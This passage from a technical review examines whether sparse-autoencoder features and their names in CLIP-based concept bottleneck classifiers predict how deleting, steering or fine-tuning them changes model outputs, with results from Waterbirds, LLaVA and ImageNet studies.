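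This is better evidence for discovery than the 2024 table, because the backbone, the classifier and the way of scoring concepts were the same. However, this method uses the autoencoder's features only to suggest phrases, so the result supports using them to choose the words on a list. It doesn't show that the features themselves classify better than concepts chosen in words.

### Cutting a large pool down

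*AnyBottle*, from October 2026, tests how many discovered features a task needs. Stammer and colleagues select features one at a time from a pool of 8,192 to bring the bottleneck closer to its teacher, an ordinary classifier. They stop when the bottleneck's accuracy is close enough to the teacher's or no longer improves.

They also tried choosing the features at random. The gap in the table is the bottleneck's accuracy, averaged over classes, minus the teacher's, in percentage points.

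| Dataset | Features chosen by the method | Gap | Features chosen at random | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (10 everyday classes) | 34 | +0.3 | 185 | +0.2 |
| Dogs (10 breeds) | 37 | −1.8 | 129 | −1.4 |
| Machines (15 types) | 110 | +0.3 | 265 | +0.4 |
| Animals and machines (20 classes) | 76 | −0.3 | 150 | −0.9 |
| Flowers (102 species) | 166 | +1.1 | 231 | +1.0 |
| Skin lesions (7 types) | 447 | −2.2 | 428 | −11.7 |

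On every dataset except the lesions, a few hundred random features classified about as well as the chosen ones. Careful selection gave much shorter lists of features, and the chosen features were also more consistent. The image regions that most activated each feature had an average similarity score of 0.36 for chosen features and 0.27 for random ones. For these five tasks, accuracy is a very weak indicator of whether a bottleneck has the right concepts, even when it uses fewer than 300.

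The lesions were different, probably because the autoencoder had learned from web images, which rarely show skin under a dermatologist's lens. Training the autoencoder further on each task helped most on the lesions, but the bottleneck still needed 135 features there to reach 90% of its final accuracy, compared with 27 or fewer on Imagenette, the dogs and the mixed set.

They also train the final classifier to work with any number of features, taken in the order the method chose them. Each training step uses only the features up to a random point in that order. When classifying a picture, the classifier can then stop adding features as soon as it is confident. It needed two features to recognise a gorilla with 90% confidence, but 14 to reach 95% for a polar bear.

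Stammer and colleagues compared AnyBottle with four other bottlenecks, including Discover-then-Name and LF-CBM. Because the methods use different backbones, they measured the gap between each method and a teacher trained on the same backbone. AnyBottle's gap was as good as or better than the others' on every dataset except the lesion dataset, where Discover-then-Name did better with about ten times as many concepts. AnyBottle used fewer concepts than the others on all but one dataset.

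A bottleneck can look good by this measure when its teacher is weak. Stammer and colleagues also tested the method on text. For a set of news articles, one teacher was a language model that had not been trained for the task. The bottleneck slightly beat this teacher with 70.5% accuracy, but a linear classifier on all the active features reached 88.3%. With a trained teacher, the bottleneck needed only about 94 features to reach 90.4%, the same accuracy as a linear classifier using more than 31,000.

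## Whether editing a named concept has the effect its name predicts

Editing the model reveals a wrong name more easily than reading an explanation does. "Street" looks like a sensible reason to predict "crosswalk" even if the feature responds to tall buildings or to grey pictures in general. If the name is right, setting the feature to zero should lower the "crosswalk" score of pictures that show a street and leave the scores of other pictures unchanged.

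In Discover-then-Name, deleting a feature subtracts exactly its activation times its weight from a class's score, so the size of the change is known in advance regardless of the feature's name. The name predicts only which images' scores will change. An edit therefore tests where the feature is active, including the weak activations that the 2024 user study left out.

An edit can also fail when the name is right. For example, "crosswalk" depends on two features named "intersection", so deleting one leaves the other in place. Edits are easier to interpret in a classifier with only a few concepts.

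### Birds on the wrong background

Rao and colleagues built such a classifier for Waterbirds-100, a set of pictures of land birds and water birds. In the training pictures, every land bird has land behind it and every water bird has water, so a classifier can label them all correctly from the background alone. The test pictures contain all four combinations of bird and background. Rao and colleagues trained the classifier on the features of their ResNet-50 autoencoder with a weight penalty of 10, though they had tried at most 1 for the other datasets. They then kept the five largest weights for each class and set the rest to zero.

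They sorted the ten remaining concepts by hand, going by the names:

| Class | Bird concepts | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Land bird | sparrow, parrot, crow | forest, clic |
| Water bird | gull, ducks | landing, beach, canoeing |

Suppose a picture shows a duck in a forest. The concept "forest" adds 1.5 to the score for "land bird" and "crow" adds 0.2, while "ducks" adds 1.1 to the score for "water bird". The classifier answers "land bird", by 1.7 to 1.1. Without "forest", it answers "water bird", by 1.1 to 0.2. Rao and colleagues ran the classifier once with only the bird concepts and once with only the other concepts, and measured the percentage of correct answers each time.

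| Test pictures | All ten concepts | Bird concepts only | Other concepts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 82.8 | 89.4 | 60.8 |
| Land birds on land | 98.6 | 96.8 | 95.0 |
| Land birds on water | 71.3 | 86.6 | 28.5 |
| Water birds on water | 93.3 | 91.4 | 85.8 |
| Water birds on land | 57.5 | 71.3 | 28.8 |

The changes go in the direction the names predict. Removing the background concepts raises accuracy where the background misleads and lowers it slightly where it helps. Without the bird concepts, the classifier misclassifies most birds shown on the wrong background. The overall figures need careful reading, because they fit the group figures only if about 78% of the test pictures show land birds. In that case, a model that always answered "land bird" would be about 78% accurate, only five points below the unedited classifier.

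This is mostly evidence about the weights. The training pictures gave the classifier no reason to prefer birds to backgrounds, and the edits show how much it relied on each. They are weaker evidence about the names, because the test only sorted ten names into birds and everything else. If the "sparrow" feature responded to finches, or the "parrot" feature to penguins, the sorting and every number in the table would be the same. The test would therefore miss many of the naming errors that Byrman and colleagues found.

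The name "clic" (French for "click") gives no clue to what the feature responds to, or even whether it relates to birds. Rao and colleagues put it with the non-bird concepts. It is also unclear whether "landing" relates to birds, since it could refer to a jetty, an aeroplane or a duck coming down on a pond.

Unless the backgrounds differed between the groups, at least one of the five "other" concepts responds partly to the bird. The classifier that uses only these five concepts answered "land bird" for 95.0% of land birds on land but only 71.2% of water birds on land. On water, it gave that answer for 28.5% of land birds and 14.2% of water birds. If the concepts responded only to backgrounds, the rates for land birds and water birds would be about the same on each background.

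The bird concepts have the opposite problem, since they also seem to respond to the background. Accuracy on water birds was 35.8 points lower on land backgrounds than on water backgrounds with all ten concepts, and still 20.1 points lower with only the bird concepts. The corresponding gap for land birds shrank from 27.3 points to 10.2. Removing the other concepts therefore eliminated a little under half of the background's effect on water birds and just over 60% of its effect on land birds. A "ducks" feature that also responds to ponds, much as the "plane" feature responded to a bus station, would explain the remaining effect.

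There are only 100 ways to keep three of the land-bird concepts and two of the water-bird concepts. Running all of them as a control would help separate the contribution of the names from that of the weights, because it would show whether the choice based on names was among the best or whether many others did as well.

Sorting by hand also doesn't scale to a classifier with thousands of concepts. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead uses labels to choose which concepts to edit, on the full test sets of ImageNet and the 200 bird species. For each picture, it raises the score of every concept labelled as present by an amount based on the 90th percentile of positive activations, then classifies again with about five concepts per class. It attributes the benefit to the training that ties each score to its named concept. It also includes an edit in the style of the 2020 bottlenecks.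 The model answers "barbershop" because of the concept "a sign that says barbershop", although no such sign is visible, and setting that score to 0 corrects the answer.

### Similar gains without names

The edited bird classifier's worst-group accuracy rose by 13.8 points, from 57.5% to 71.3%. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) reports a 13.5-point rise in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with a method that uses no concepts. The method rescales the embeddings to vary equally in every direction, then trains an ordinary linear probe. The paper attributes the gain to the probe relying less on simple features, which in these pictures often means the background. The two set-ups differ, so the figures can't be used to rank the methods, but a gain of this size doesn't require correct names.

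Other ways of splitting up CLIP also improve accuracy on Waterbirds. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) splits the embeddings into 50 concepts and rebuilds them without those linked to the background, which improved CLIP's worst-group accuracy by 22.6% with no classifier training. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) gets its concepts from CLIP's weights, without any images. Removing the components whose assigned concepts related to backgrounds improved both overall and worst-group accuracy. Because this method uses names to decide what to remove, its result is some evidence that names can guide an edit. These results suggest that CLIP keeps birds and backgrounds fairly separate, which makes Waterbirds an easy test for any method that can tell the two apart.

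### Turning a feature up

Besides deleting a feature, researchers can steer it, which means raising its activation, rebuilding the embedding and observing what the model does with the result. This tests the feature's dictionary vector, whereas deletion tests the autoencoder's encoder.

Steering can't test nearest-word names if CLIP is also used to score the result. Steering changes an embedding a to a + αp, where p is the feature's dictionary vector, and the direction of this sum approaches that of p as α grows. The feature's name is by definition the word closest to p, so that name will eventually score highest however badly it describes the pictures. The arch-bridge feature would pass this test under the name "prague" if the vocabulary had no closer word.

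For features inside the network, the result isn't fixed in advance. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on the layers of CLIP's image encoder. They raised one feature at a time as far as it would go and measured how CLIP's probabilities shifted over a vocabulary of words. Their score adds up the squared changes. If steering moves all the probability onto n words in equal shares, the score is

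n × (1/n)² = 1/n

A feature that makes CLIP answer with one word scores 1, and one that spreads its effect over ten words scores 0.1. A feature counted as steerable if it scored above 0.1. In a late layer, 1,322 of the 12,000 sampled features (11%) passed, and about 100 of those moved all the probability onto one word. One of the strongest makes CLIP answer "dragon". The features could steer CLIP toward about 550 of the 5,000 words in the vocabulary, compared with only about 50 for the network's own neurons.

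The other features either had little effect or affected many words, sometimes thousands. Joseph and colleagues suggest that these features may not matter to CLIP's answers, may work only in combination, or may have no matching word in the vocabulary. They also caution that a feature could promote a few unrelated words, such as "carrot" and "organization", and still look specific. Their score measures how concentrated an effect is, so a feature with a high score can still have the wrong name.

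### Reading a feature and steering it

Kulkarni (CVPR 2026) compares each feature's effect with its name, using a model other than CLIP to judge the result. The paper studies large vision-language models such as LLaVA, in which a language model answers questions about a picture using the output of CLIP's image encoder. The autoencoder has 65,536 features and works on the late CLIP layer whose output LLaVA uses.

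One of each feature's two scores, interpretability, measures how well a name fits the feature's activations. CLIP-Dissect, which Rao and colleagues used for single neurons, calculates this score from CLIP's similarity between every word on a list and every picture in a collection. It names the feature with the word whose similarities across the pictures best match the feature's activations, and the score is the quality of that match.

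To measure steerability, Kulkarni shows LLaVA a blank white picture and asks what it contains, in exactly one word. Kulkarni sets one feature to a high activation of 50 before passing the result to the language model. A separate text model then scores how similar LLaVA's answer is to the feature's name. With the "dishwasher" feature turned up, LLaVA answered "dishwasher", but with "file cabinet" it answered "fax", and with "rubble" it answered "shadow".

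Kulkarni divides the features into four groups by whether they score above or below the average on each measure:

| Group | Share of features |
|---|---|
| High on both | 18.84% |
| High interpretability, low steerability | 19.87% |
| Low interpretability, high steerability | 25.03% |
| Low on both | 36.26% |

About 81% of the features fall below average on at least one measure. This overstates the problem, because any cutoff at the average puts many features below it. Kulkarni also tried a less arbitrary cutoff for steerability, the average score of CLIP's own neurons, and 29.14% of features then passed both tests.

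In the table, 38.7% of features have high interpretability and 43.9% have high steerability. If the two scores were independent, 17.0% of features would be high on both, and the actual share is 18.84%. Knowing that a name fits a feature's pictures therefore barely helps predict whether turning the feature up will produce what the name describes. The same calculation for a version of LLaVA with a different image encoder gives 18.8% expected and 19.82% observed.

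### Pruning features and adding requested concepts

Kulkarni's remedy is the concept bottleneck sparse autoencoder. It adds each feature's two scores, keeps the 30,000 features with the highest totals and deletes the rest. It then adds concepts that a user asks for and the remaining features don't cover, which answers the argument from coverage in favour of choosing concepts in words. In the published version, about 2,170 concepts came back this way, from a list made for ImageNet. The rebuilt vector becomes

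â = W_D z + V c + d

where z holds the activations of the 30,000 retained features, V has a dictionary vector for each requested concept, c holds the scores of those concepts with all but the five strongest set to zero, and d is a constant vector.

The retained features stay frozen while the new part is trained with three losses. The first makes â closely match the original vector. The second makes each concept score follow CLIP's similarity between the picture and the concept's name, as in the bottleneck of Oikarinen and colleagues. The third, which is meant to make steering work, feeds â back into the concept encoder and requires the scores to match CLIP's similarities again, so the vector for "rubber" has to add something the encoder scores as rubber.

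Averaged over two LLaVA models and UnCLIP, which generates images from CLIP embeddings, interpretability rose by 32.1% and steerability by 14.5%. The results for the original LLaVA show where the gains came from. The steerability column uses the test in which all other features are set to zero.

| Features | Interpretability | Steerability |
|---|---|---|
| All 65,536 original features | 0.154 | 0.198 |
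| Discarded features | 0.084 | 0.144 |
| Retained features | 0.238 | 0.263 |
| Added concepts | 0.323 | 0.231 |
| Final autoencoder | 0.244 | 0.261 |

The retained features are unchanged. Their average is higher because Kulkarni removed the lowest scorers, using much the same scores that were later used to measure the gain. The added concepts slightly lowered the average steerability. They had the highest interpretability, but they were trained to follow CLIP's similarities, and the interpretability measure also relies on CLIP, though on a larger version. An autoencoder made only of requested concepts, with no discovered features, scored 0.308 and 0.238 on the two measures, better than the original autoencoder on both.

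Discarding features loses information that the two scores don't measure. When features were deleted one at a time, those that score low on both measures did the most damage to the reconstruction, about four times as much per feature as those that score high on both, although Kulkarni describes the low-scoring group as largely inactive. Much of what CLIP represents is apparently in features that have no clear name and don't steer LLaVA in a way that fits one. Pruning by steerability alone lowered CLIP's ImageNet accuracy on the rebuilt vectors from 74.07% to 70.99%, even with the added concepts, while pruning by both scores kept it at 73.78%.

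### How far this applies to a CLIP classifier

Kulkarni argues that Discover-then-Name is prone to the same limitations. The evidence applies better to interpretability than to steerability. Both methods use sparse autoencoders on CLIP, so both are likely to have features that no word fits, and raters in 2024 found some. But the proportion of such features could differ a lot, because Kulkarni's autoencoder has a different design and eight times as many features, and it uses a different layer and different training images.

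A concept's steerability depends on the model that receives the edited vector. Kulkarni compared the steerability scores of 1,329 requested concepts in LLaVA and in UnCLIP, an image generator, and found a correlation of 0.06. The two systems read different layers of different versions of CLIP, and the paper scores them differently, which may account for some of the disagreement. Still, a LLaVA score that barely predicts the score in UnCLIP is a poor guide to how editing the concept would affect a classifier.

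A bottleneck classifier also processes the features much more simply than LLaVA, which passes the edited vectors through many layers where a change may have no effect or a different one. In the classifier of Rao and colleagues, every edit has its full effect, so a feature can only fail by being active on the wrong pictures. An activation of 50 on a blank picture is also far above the activations in their examples, which are below 0.1, although the scales of two autoencoders aren't directly comparable.

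Steering is still useful for checking what a dictionary vector means, as long as the check doesn't rely on CLIP's word similarities. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) reconstructs a picture after changing a feature and uses the visible difference as evidence of what the feature means. A person could then compare that difference with the feature's name.

### Fine-tuning CLIP through its features

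The edits so far change one decision or one classifier, whereas *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) uses features to control how CLIP itself changes during further training. Ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet raised a CLIP model's accuracy on that dataset from 68.3% to 81.3%, but the features active before and after overlapped by only 19%, as measured with an autoencoder trained on the original CLIP. That autoencoder could also no longer reconstruct the fine-tuned model's embeddings.

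Their method, SAE-FT, adds two penalties to the classification loss. Let Δa be the change in a picture's embedding since fine-tuning began, and Δz the change in its feature activations:

L = CE + λ₁ ‖Δa − W_D Δz‖² + λ₂ × (average activation of newly active features)

The first penalty keeps each change within what the dictionary can express. The second penalises turning on features that were off for this picture in the original CLIP. The autoencoder always has 16 of its 2,048 features active, so a picture that can't gain new features has to keep the old ones and change their strengths. The autoencoder stays fixed, and the finished classifier doesn't use it.

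In one example, the original CLIP mistakes a pirate ship for a schooner. The feature that Morelli and colleagues associate with schooners is the most active, and the feature for pirate ships comes second. After fine-tuning, the order reverses and the model answers correctly, while the schooner feature stays active at a lower strength. This is consistent with decisions depending on these features as their names suggest.

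The overall results are less favorable to the features. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet and average accuracy on four harder variants, which include sketches and other renderings of the same classes. Feature overlap is the share of features in common with the original CLIP.

| Training | ImageNet | Harder variants | Feature overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 68.3 | 59.5 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3 | 59.1 | 0.19 |
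| Penalty on any change in the embedding | 82.8 | 64.5 | 0.67 |
| SAE-FT | 82.9 | 64.6 | 0.78 |

A plain penalty on the squared size of the change in the embeddings, which doesn't use features, did almost exactly as well. Most of the benefit therefore comes from keeping the embeddings close to where they were, as Morelli and colleagues acknowledge. SAE-FT had a larger lead on wildlife camera photographs, a task on which the original CLIP does badly. On those unlike the training set, it scored 38.1 against 34.7 for the plain penalty, with a standard deviation of 1.6 between runs.

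The method also depends on the size of the dictionary. Accuracy on one of the harder variants was 52.6% with 2,048 features, but 48.4% with half as many and 48.3% with twice as many. Morelli and colleagues kept the penalty strengths fixed in this test, so retuning them might recover some of the loss.

The pirate ship example doesn't show that the features caused the change in the answer. Fine-tuning altered the whole embedding, including the roughly quarter of its variance that the dictionary doesn't reconstruct, and the classifier uses all of it. The activations show what changed in terms a person can follow, but something else in the embedding could have corrected the answer. A direct test would take the original CLIP, lower the schooner feature and raise the pirate ship feature by the amounts seen after fine-tuning, and leave everything else alone. If the answer changed to "pirate ship"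 and the same edit didn't affect pictures without ships, the two names would have predicted the effect of the edit.
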